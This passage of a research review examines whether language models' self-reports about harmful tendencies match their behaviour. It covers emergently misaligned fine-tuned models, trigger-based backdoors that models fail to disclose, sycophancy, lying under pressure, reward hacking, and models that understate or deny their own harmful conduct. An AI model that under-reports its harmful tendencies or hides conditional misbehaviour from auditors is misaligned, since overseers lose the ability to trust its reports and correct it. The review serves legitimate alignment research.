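In score prediction, the model predicts the harm score a judge would give its answer, either before writing the answer or after seeing it. Every model guessed too high for its harmless answers and too low for its harmful ones. A model with no information that guessed 3 every time would make the same errors, since it would be two points too high whenever the judge gave a 1 and two points too low whenever the judge gave a 5. The low guesses for harmful answers are therefore not clear evidence of poor insight. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish their result from this effect, called regression to the mean.

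Asking models to rate other models' answers is more promising because it requires no claim about the self. If a model rates another model's dangerous advice as harmful but denies giving such advice itself, it can evidently identify the harm and fails only in its own case. But some models are poor judges of harm in general, and for them a low score would reflect limited ability. The fine-tuned models' ratings of each other also drifted towards the middle of the scale.

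The results of these tests also conflict. The fine-tuned models fell into two sharply different groups on output recognition, but those groups did not differ notably on score prediction. One of the tests may not measure insight, or they may measure different parts of it. An established measure would need to give stable results for the same model and predict something other than the self-report, and no test has done both. For now, researchers can measure a reporting gap but cannot attribute it to poor insight.

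### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers have compared self-reports with behaviour in many ordinary models, meaning models not deliberately corrupted. Most of these studies cover traits such as agreeableness and impulsiveness, and behaviour such as how many cards a model turns over in a gambling game, rather than harm. A model could describe its impulsiveness poorly and its harmful tendencies accurately, or the reverse, so these studies mainly test whether models describe themselves accurately in general.

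Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models two questionnaires designed for people, one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The models then did text versions of psychology tasks. One was a gambling game in which they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. For this task, the models answered a moral dilemma, read a user's conflicting opinion and answered again. Other tasks measured implicit stereotypes and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The researchers ran each test 27 times per model, varying the standing instructions and the amount of randomness.

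Han and colleagues found that about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest model from Alibaba's Qwen family matched the human directions reliably more often than chance. When the researchers instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

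This is weaker evidence of inaccurate self-report than it first appears. The test assumes that an agreeable model should be sycophantic because agreeable people tend to be. Even in people, the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour is rarely above about .20. If agreeableness has little to do with sycophancy in language models, a model could describe its agreeableness correctly and still fail the test.

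*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched its questions to behaviour much more closely. The researchers took 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded each as a tendency in giving advice. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with each statement. The researchers also turned each statement into 16 dilemmas in which a user asks what to do, with one option that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one dilemma, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. The models answered each dilemma 20 times, and a judge model recorded which option they recommended.

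Everyone in the human comparison group would have waited before buying the trip, but Grok 4 recommended booking it. To compare the models' recommendations with their self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues excluded dilemmas like this one and used only those on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

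That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. People were also divided over these dilemmas, so a model that chooses the impulsive option slightly more than half the time is not unusually impulsive. There is also no rule for converting a 3 on a seven-point scale into a percentage. Comparing how models rank on each measure is better evidence because it does not depend on how the two scales line up. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with advice consistent with it, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

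Traits designed for people may also be the wrong ones to ask language models about. Contreras therefore wrote questions about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and derived five traits from the answers. Across 25 models, the average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was .09. The highest was .40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even that is compatible with no relationship.

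Guardedness, which covers caution and readiness to refuse, is the most relevant of the five to safety. The human ratings of it were the most reliable, so raters were seeing real differences between models. The models' self-ratings correlated −.14 with those ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. This error differs from the one in the clinical argument because a model that overstates its willingness to help is not denying a harmful trait or necessarily making itself look better.

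### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) later tested whether better questions would narrow the gap. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that action. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

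The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks similar to those in the earlier study. The questions came in two opposing versions. For sycophancy, one version asked about relying on independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. Behaviour scored higher the better it fitted the policy in the questions. Every model answered the questions and did the task in a single conversation, and the researchers then repeated the experiment on the same models with the two parts in separate conversations. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each case, and the last column shows how consistent the behaviour itself was between the two set-ups:

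| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Specific questions worked better than broad ones. Within one conversation, they averaged .40 on the three tasks that involve deliberate choice, which is close to the human figure. Big Five questions reached no more than .07 on the same tasks.

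The sycophancy results show why the first column is not enough. The models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement, but when those questions were in a separate conversation, several of the same models gave in at least 75% of the time. Answering the questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same chat would get reassuring results from both, and both could be wrong about how the model behaves with users.

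Measuring self-reports and behavior in separate conversations also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people usually fill in a questionnaire and act on their intentions later. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a reliably positive relationship between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues then tried giving the models detailed personas, in case they lacked a stable character to describe. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but none of the other nine models began to behave in line with what they reported.

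Agreement on honesty mostly survived the separation, although Kocielnik and colleagues treat this as provisional because the two versions of the honesty questions were not true opposites. On implicit bias, the scoring method may explain the strongly negative figures more simply than the idea that models stereotype more when they more firmly intend not to. The models' behaviour on this task hardly varied, and most of them stereotyped heavily whatever the questions said. If a model strongly endorses the unbiased policy and only weakly endorses the intuitive one, but stereotypes to the same degree every time, the scoring method will produce a negative correlation. The result is still relevant to harmful tendencies because the models stated intentions that their behaviour did not match.

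Self-reports were thus most likely to be accurate when the question named the behaviour and the behaviour stayed the same from one conversation to the next. If a model's sycophancy depends on what it has just read, it may have no single level of sycophancy to report. Attributing the error in its self-report to poor insight would assume a stable trait that the model may not have.

### Predicting harmful conduct

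Blandfort and Pawar come closest to measuring the reporting gap for harm in ordinary models. They ran nine sets of tests on nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Several sets measured harmful conduct, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Each set covered many situations, which for sycophancy were academic subjects. In each subject, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict its own rates.

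The models' predictions were almost useless for telling which situations were worse, with an average correlation of .04 between predicted and measured rates. The models also under-reported, with an average reporting gap of 0.19 that rose to 0.42 on PropensityBench, a test of misuse. Much of the under-reporting came from models denying a behavior entirely. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted a 0% rate of caving in to users on every subject.

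Some of the low correlation could come from noise in the measurements, so Blandfort and Pawar calculated how well a perfect predictor could have done and excluded cases where behaviour was too noisy or too constant to predict. When they asked models only which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, the correlation rose to .22, perhaps because the models no longer had to give an incriminating number. Showing models the exact test questions raised it to .24, still less than a third of what a perfect predictor could have achieved. The most advanced models did not do detectably better than smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

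In the most informative comparison, the researchers asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself. When the model could see the exact test questions, these answers predicted its own behaviour about as well as its self-reports did (.28 against .24). But on tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description of the situation estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general.

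The models could therefore produce higher, more realistic estimates of harmful behaviour, but gave lower ones when asked about themselves. A failure to recognise the behaviour or see it as a problem would not easily explain this difference. The models may have been describing themselves flatteringly or deliberately under-reporting, and the experiments could not fully separate the two.

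## How a model arrives at a description of itself

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user who disputed a correct answer. Under the clinical argument, we would explain this denial by assuming that the model had examined its own conduct and found nothing wrong. But a language model can give the same answer without examining its conduct. Its developers may have trained it to give that answer, it may have absorbed a pattern from its training examples, or it may be voicing a character who would say this. It might also have information about itself that no outsider has. These sources produce wrong answers under different conditions, so a gap between a model's self-report and its behavior is hard to explain without knowing which source produced the report.

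### Trained self-description

The simplest way for a model to arrive at a description of itself is to learn one in training. Developers supply or reward example answers in which the assistant describes itself, and the model later produces similar ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to. The description is correct, but the model has not examined its own architecture, and it would give a different description just as fluently if its developers had trained it to.

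"I am honest" is different because it can stop being true. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes an assistant on sales transcripts, and the assistant begins to exaggerate what the products can do. The transcripts contain a lot of exaggeration but nothing about the assistant's character, so the fine-tuning does not directly change its answer to "Are you honest?" The answer may still change, as self-ratings do in many models with emergent misalignment, but it may also stay the same.

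If models mostly give generic answers like this, each model's self-description should fit other models about as well as it fits the model that gave it. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models had seen the exact test questions, their self-predictions correlated .27 with their own behaviour and .25 with the behaviour of other models. The models differed enough that accurate self-predictions could have fit their own behaviour much better. On tests of whether an AI agent follows company policy, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model.

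Generic self-descriptions probably don't come only from developers. Blandfort and Pawar attribute them to a shared picture of AI assistants that models learn from text about such systems. But on PropensityBench, the misuse test, models flatly denied misuse when the question named any particular model, which may be because developers trained them to deny it.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the fine-tuning changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their behaviour from before the fine-tuning.

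### Inference from training examples

Fine-tuning sometimes updates a model's description of itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that followed a policy without stating it. Some models learned to take the riskier of two options, and others learned to write code with security flaws. When asked about themselves, the models described the policy they had learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes one such answer, "The code I write is insecure". The ability to describe a learned behaviour without seeing examples of it in the prompt is called behavioural self-awareness.

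Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the tasks on smaller open models. In the third, called Make Me Say, a model learns to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word without the user noticing. The table gives the share of answers that Bozoukov and colleagues classified as self-aware, with a range where two methods of fine-tuning gave different results:

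| Learned behaviour | Example of a question | Self-aware answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky lotteries | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82–85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66–72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 56–68% |

The models did worst on Make Me Say, the task most relevant to covert harm because success depends on hiding the aim. Still, random guessing among ten words would be right only 10% of the time.

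Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation of how a model gets from a set of risky choices to the word "risky". They fine-tuned a model with an adapter, a small addition that leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to a layer's output. If the layer has weights *W* and input *x*, its new output is

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

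where *A* and *B* are small matrices learned in fine-tuning, α sets the size of the correction, and *r* limits how many independent directions it can take. Wang and colleagues set *r* to 64, so the correction could have pointed in very different directions for different texts. Instead it nearly always lay along one line, even when the model was reading about the Battle of Trafalgar. The fine-tuning had in effect added a nearly constant vector to the model's internal activity. When the researchers trained such a vector on its own, without an adapter, it produced both the risky choices and the self-description.

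The same push towards the concept of risk therefore affects both which lottery the model picks and which word it uses to describe itself. The model need not have observed its choices. It also need not have learned anything about itself in particular, because the push might make it answer "risk" when asked what the user prefers. Researchers can check this by asking the model the same question about other people.

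This process could miss two kinds of harmful tendency. The first is unrelated to the behaviour in the examples. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated. When they added one vector and asked about the other behaviour, at most 22% of answers were self-aware. A model that reports writing insecure code may therefore be no more likely to report another harmful tendency, just as a patient may be aware of only some symptoms.

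The other is a tendency that appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to avoid them otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples. But when asked whether its behaviour depended on a hidden trigger, it answered less accurately than it had before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues got better results on this task, so models don't always fail at it. If an auditor doesn't know the trigger, the model will behave safely throughout the audit and may well report that it is safe.

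### Speaking in character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. On the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network initially gives a 98% probability to the assistant being a conscientious programmer and 2% to its being malicious. The conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers and the malicious one in 50%. One insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the probability to about one half, and a second raises it to 98%. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment. The same reasoning explains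 why the broad misalignment disappears when users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

On this account, a model can describe itself correctly without inspecting anything, because it answers as its character would. A boastful villain will truthfully say he is malicious, but a con artist will falsely say he is harmless.

Characters also supply details that have no basis in the system. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. An auditor who takes such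 answers literally will record problems that don't exist.

Training a model on a description of itself can also change its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training an assistant to call itself honest might therefore make it somewhat more honest, and so help to make the description accurate.

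This source is most likely to miss harmful behaviour that is out of character. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings exploit faults in the network that distort its portrayal of the assistant. If so, "I refuse harmful requests" could accurately describe the character even though the system that users are dealing with sometimes complies.

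### Privileged access

A model could use any of these sources to report on itself accurately, but an outsider could have the same information. A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same data would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to a person's access to her own hunger, which she can feel directly but others have to infer from her expression or what she tells them.

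In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked models to predict a property of an answer, such as its second character or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option, without giving the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's answers. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, did so 31.8% of the time. When both were trained to predict GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more data about Llama did not close the gap.

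Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. The training included no questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour still matched the new behaviour more often (35.4%) than the old (21.7%). In the retail example, by contrast, the self-description was outdated.

A model may predict its own behaviour by internally simulating the start of its answer and then reading off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, for instance when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. On sycophancy, which is more relevant to harm, models trained to predict whether they would switch answers under pressure did better than chance, but no better than other models predicting the same behaviour. Llama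 predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible explanation for this kind of result. A model can work out a property of one short answer in a single computation, but how often it gives harmful advice is a fact about thousands of possible conversations, which no single computation contains. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 the measured record of another model's behaviour. Sonnet 4 predicted how that model would behave in other situations better (.28) than the model itself did from the same record (.19). If a model had private information about its own tendencies, that information was not enough to make its predictions as good as Sonnet 4's.

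Binder and colleagues' models also needed training to predict themselves. Before that training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models without such training, comparing their judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. That overview describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

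### Detecting a change in internal state

To test whether a model's internal states affect its self-reports, Lindsey isolated the pattern of internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", added it to a Claude model's activity, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The models in public use reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

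Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. First, it must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Third, the state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the state as one of its own, rather than the state just making a particular word more likely. A memorised "I am honest" fails the second requirement. If a model with a risk vector answers "risk", the answer may meet the second requirement but fail the fourth. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that Claude models meet the fourth.

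Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be noticing that something is unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, but they also reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when asked to choose between a manipulated prompt and a manipulated internal state, the models could not tell the two apart. Only Anthropic can run the experiment on the Claude models Lindsey used, so the objection may not apply to them. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the related criticism that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept.

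*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides newer evidence on the other side. It altered a model's internal states without changing the visible text, and identified components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it locates the change. The paper interprets this as a form of metacognition, meaning that the model processes information about its own state before answering. Singh and colleagues had called for evidence about mechanisms because accurate reports alone cannot establish metacognition. A simple rule that reported tampering whenever internal activity passed some threshold could also be accurate, without representing anything about the model's own thoughts.

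The dispute matters less for harmful tendencies. If models detect injections because the injections are unusual, they may not detect a tendency that fine-tuning has made normal for them, such as always giving reckless advice.

### Knowing what they can do

Other researchers have studied whether models can assess their own abilities, which are easier to verify. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests this through models' behavior rather than their self-reports. In one game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, so a model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Many models did so to some extent, even after Ackerman controlled for obvious signs of difficulty such as question length. But the effect was weak, with a correlation of at most .3 between choosing to answer a question and having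 answered it correctly earlier. The models' choices often depended at least as much on how hard the question looked as on their own uncertainty.

Models overestimate their abilities when asked about them directly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline paid tasks, half of which they were able to solve, and they lost money for each failure. Even after seeing themselves fail, all of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

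The models' decisions to accept or decline work were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so the overestimates were not just a confident way of talking. These results come from models released by late 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. They matter to the clinical argument because the models made flattering errors even where they had no harmful trait to deny. A model that underestimates its harmfulness may simply be too optimistic about itself in general.

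### Telling the sources apart

An accurate self-report does not show that a model has introspected, since every one of these sources can produce one. To separate them, researchers need a case in which they predict different answers. Suppose they fine-tune a model on risky investment advice, and tests reveal an unplanned side effect. The model now recommends unproven supplements in a third of medical conversations, but it still firmly advises people not to drive after drinking. The researchers then ask the model about its advice on all three subjects:

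| Source of the answer | Risky investments | Unproven supplements | Driving after drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained self-description | Denies recommending them | Denies recommending them | Says it advises against it |
| Inference from training examples | Admits recommending them | Denies recommending them | Says it advises against it |
| Speaking as a reckless adviser | Admits recommending them | Admits recommending them | Wrongly says it encourages it |
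| Privileged access | Admits recommending them | Admits it, at about the right rate | Says it advises against it |

The question about investments is the least informative because three of the four sources lead to the same correct answer. The question about the side effect is more useful because the training examples don't mention it. The question about driving shows whether the model is reporting its behaviour or playing a role. A model could still get all three right by guessing well, so the researchers should also give a second model the same training examples and a sample of the first model's answers. If the second model predicts how often the first gives supplement advice as well as the first does, the first has shown no privileged access to its own behaviour.

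A model's answer about itself may draw on several sources at once, and these sources can overlap. For example, the vector that makes a model call itself risky could also represent a reckless character. Binder and colleagues' test of changed behaviour is close to this design, but it used properties such as the second character of an answer rather than harmful conduct. Blandfort and Pawar compared models with outsiders on harmful conduct and found that models had no clear advantage in predicting themselves. When a model correctly admits to a harmful tendency, its training is therefore a more likely explanation than good insight. Poor insight is only one of several possible explanations when a model wrongly denies such a tendency.

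## Models trained into harmful behaviour: which admit it and which deny it

Researchers can test self-reports more cleanly by making a model harmful on purpose, because they then know what changed and can ask the model the same questions before and after. Emergent misalignment is convenient for this because the training examples contain bad behaviour in one narrow area and nothing about the model's character. Two papers from 2026 used this method, and their results seem to conflict. GPT-4.1 models that had become harmful rated themselves as more harmful, whereas three of six harmful Qwen models identified themselves as safe.

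### GPT-4.1 models that rate themselves as harmful

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* studied three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). The researchers fine-tuned one version of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning these six models on the same questions with correct answers or the same tasks with secure code. Including the three originals, they had 15 models.

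The harmful behaviour spread well beyond trivia and code. For example, when asked about intimidation in personal relationships, the full-size trivia model recommended it as a way to gain respect and suggested making threats.

The table gives averages over the three sizes. Measured harm is the judge's score for the worst of ten answers to each prompt, and self-assessed harm is the average across the four question formats. The last column shows how often the models, given hypothetical scenarios, chose the harmful option, such as accepting harm as a side effect if it served their goals.

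| Models | Measured harm | Self-assessed harm | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Trivia, misaligned | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Trivia, realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Code, misaligned | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Code, realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The models' self-assessed harm rose and fell with their measured harm, with a rank correlation of .79. The researchers conclude that developers could usefully question a fine-tuned model about itself as well as test its behaviour, but they warn that a model capable of deception might misreport.

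The correlation depends partly on which models are included. The three original models are harmless and describe themselves as harmless, so they rank lowest in both rankings. Without them, the correlation recalculated from the published scores falls to about .66. Among the six realigned models it is about .41, which is compatible with no relationship given how few models there are.

Among the six misaligned models, the correlation between harmfulness and self-rated harm is still about .79, but this mostly reflects the difference between the trivia and code models. The trivia models were more harmful and rated themselves as more harmful. Within the code group, the most harmful model (mini, at 0.56) gave itself the lowest harm score (0.24). The 15 models also aren't independent evidence, since they all descend from three original models.

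These results suggest that a developer who asks a model about its own behaviour before and after fine-tuning has a good chance of noticing if it has become much more harmful. Self-report is much less useful for deciding which of several altered models is the most harmful.

Another, simpler explanation for what the trivia models say about themselves is that they were trained to give wrong answers, and "harmful" is the wrong answer when someone asks an AI assistant whether it is harmless or harmful. The researchers also gave every model a moral questionnaire covering six values, including care, loyalty and equality, and the results offer some support for this explanation. The full-size trivia model reversed the original model's leaning on all six values. On equality, the original had on balance disagreed with the statements, and the trivia model agreed with them. A malicious character has no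 obvious reason to favour equality more, but a model that had learned to reverse its usual answers would appear to do so.

If so, one habit could have produced both the harmful answers and the admission of harm. The admission would be accurate, but the model could have made it without any knowledge of its own conduct.

### After realignment

Realignment reduced the trivia models' self-assessed harm much more than their measured harm. Measured harm fell by about 40%, from 0.71 to 0.43, while self-assessed harm fell by more than three quarters. The discrepancy was largest in the nano model, whose measured harm fell only from 0.73 to 0.60 while its self-assessed harm fell from 0.63 to 0.17. A developer who relied on the nano model's self-assessment would think realignment had worked.

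The worst-of-ten method may exaggerate this discrepancy. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time before realignment and 10% of the time afterwards. Its rate of harmful answers has fallen by two thirds, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten has fallen by only about one third, from 97% to 65%. A self-assessment that also fell by two thirds would match the change in the model's typical behaviour. The researchers analysed only the most harmful answer to each prompt, so their results do not show how much of the discrepancy arose this way.

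It is also unclear how much the realignment repaired. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted further attempts to corrupt it. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could corrupt the realigned model again, and they report that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Superficial features of the training data could likewise have affected how quickly the GPT-4.1 models' self-assessments recovered.

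Realignment can also leave harmful behaviour that appears under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. The same happened when the researchers mixed the two kinds of example in one dataset. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time in ordinary conversation, but 31.2% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

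A model that is harmful only in some contexts has no single correct answer to "Are you harmful?" If it says no in an ordinary chat, it may be right about ordinary chats but wrong about coding. This may be true of the realigned code models. Neither the harm prompts nor the self-assessment questions included coding cues, so close agreement between the two scores would not rule it out.

### Qwen models with similar harm and opposite self-descriptions

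*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* reports a similar experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on six datasets: risky financial advice, advice on extreme sports, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice. They then had each model choose between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system.

Models trained on financial, sports or medical advice picked the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The researchers call these coherent-persona models, because what they say about themselves matches their harmful behaviour. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, which the researchers call inverted-persona models, picked the aligned description every time.

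Differences in how the models described themselves did not follow differences in how harmful they were. Given ten attempts at each question, the coherent-persona models gave at least one harmful answer to between 87% and 93% of the questions. The legal model did so for 92% and the security model for 97%, although both identified as aligned. The insecure-code model was less harmful, at 65%.

The insecure-code model's choice is easier to defend than the others. A model that answers harmfully only one time in ten could have a worst-of-ten figure of 65%, and it would be right to say that it mostly resembles the aligned system. This defence doesn't apply to the security model, at least in comparison with the others, because its figure was higher than that of any model that identified as misaligned.

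The wording of the descriptions may also have mattered. In one harmful description, the AI system calls gender equality unnecessary because of innate biological differences. A model that gives reckless legal advice could accurately deny that this describes it. But the financial model's training had nothing to do with gender either, and it almost always chose the misaligned descriptions.

A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, produced the same grouping. The last column gives the Llama models' results on the output-recognition test:

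| Fine-tuning data | Qwen chose misaligned description | Llama chose misaligned description | Llama claimed its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |

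The Llama results are less extreme, but each of the six datasets falls in the same group as before, so the split is unlikely to be an accident of one model or one training run. Nobody has yet identified what the datasets in each group have in common. Five of the six consist of bad advice, so a general habit of giving wrong answers does not explain why legal and medical advice have opposite effects, though it might explain the GPT-4.1 trivia models.

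### Disowned answers and internal directions

The output-recognition test gave even clearer results in Qwen. The financial, sports and medical models identified 99%, 93% and 88% of their highly harmful answers as their own, but identified their harmless ones no more often than chance. The insecure-code model instead identified 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its highly harmful ones.

However, the models may not have recognised their own answers. The original Qwen model wrote the alternative to each answer, making it harmful if the real answer was harmless and harmless if the real answer was harmful. The insecure-code model picked the harmless option 97% of the time when that was its own answer, and 86% of the time when its own answer was the harmful one. Most of the result therefore comes from a strong preference for the harmless option, and authorship made only a small difference.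 The same reasoning applies to the financial model, except that it preferred the harmful option. Pairing each harmful answer with an equally harmful one from another model would test recognition better.

The test is still useful for measuring which kind of answer a model treats as typical of itself. Interpreted this way, its results are consistent with the model's choice between two descriptions.

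The researchers also looked for the split inside the Qwen models. They took each model's average internal activity during harmful answers and subtracted its average during harmless ones, which gives a direction associated with harm. They obtained a second direction by subtracting the average activity when the model rated itself as aligned from the average when it rated itself as misaligned. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* agree:

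cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between the internal directions for harm and self-assessment was close to 0 in every model, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Classifiers trained to detect harmful answers from internal activity did not reliably detect self-reported misalignment, and those trained to detect self-reported misalignment did not reliably detect harmful answers. The researchers suggest that the models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, so one can change without the other.

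This would explain how an inverted-persona model is possible, but not why only three of the models are like that, because the directions were also nearly at right angles in the coherent-persona models, where harm and self-description agree. The finding is also less surprising than it sounds, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, and the researchers were comparing activity during full answers to questions with activity during very short self-ratings. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

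### Why the two sets of results are compatible

On the same four question formats that the GPT-4.1 researchers used, the inverted-persona models rated their own misalignment at between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The misaligned GPT-4.1 code models averaged 0.40 on the same scale. On this measure, models trained on insecure code gave similar answers in both studies.

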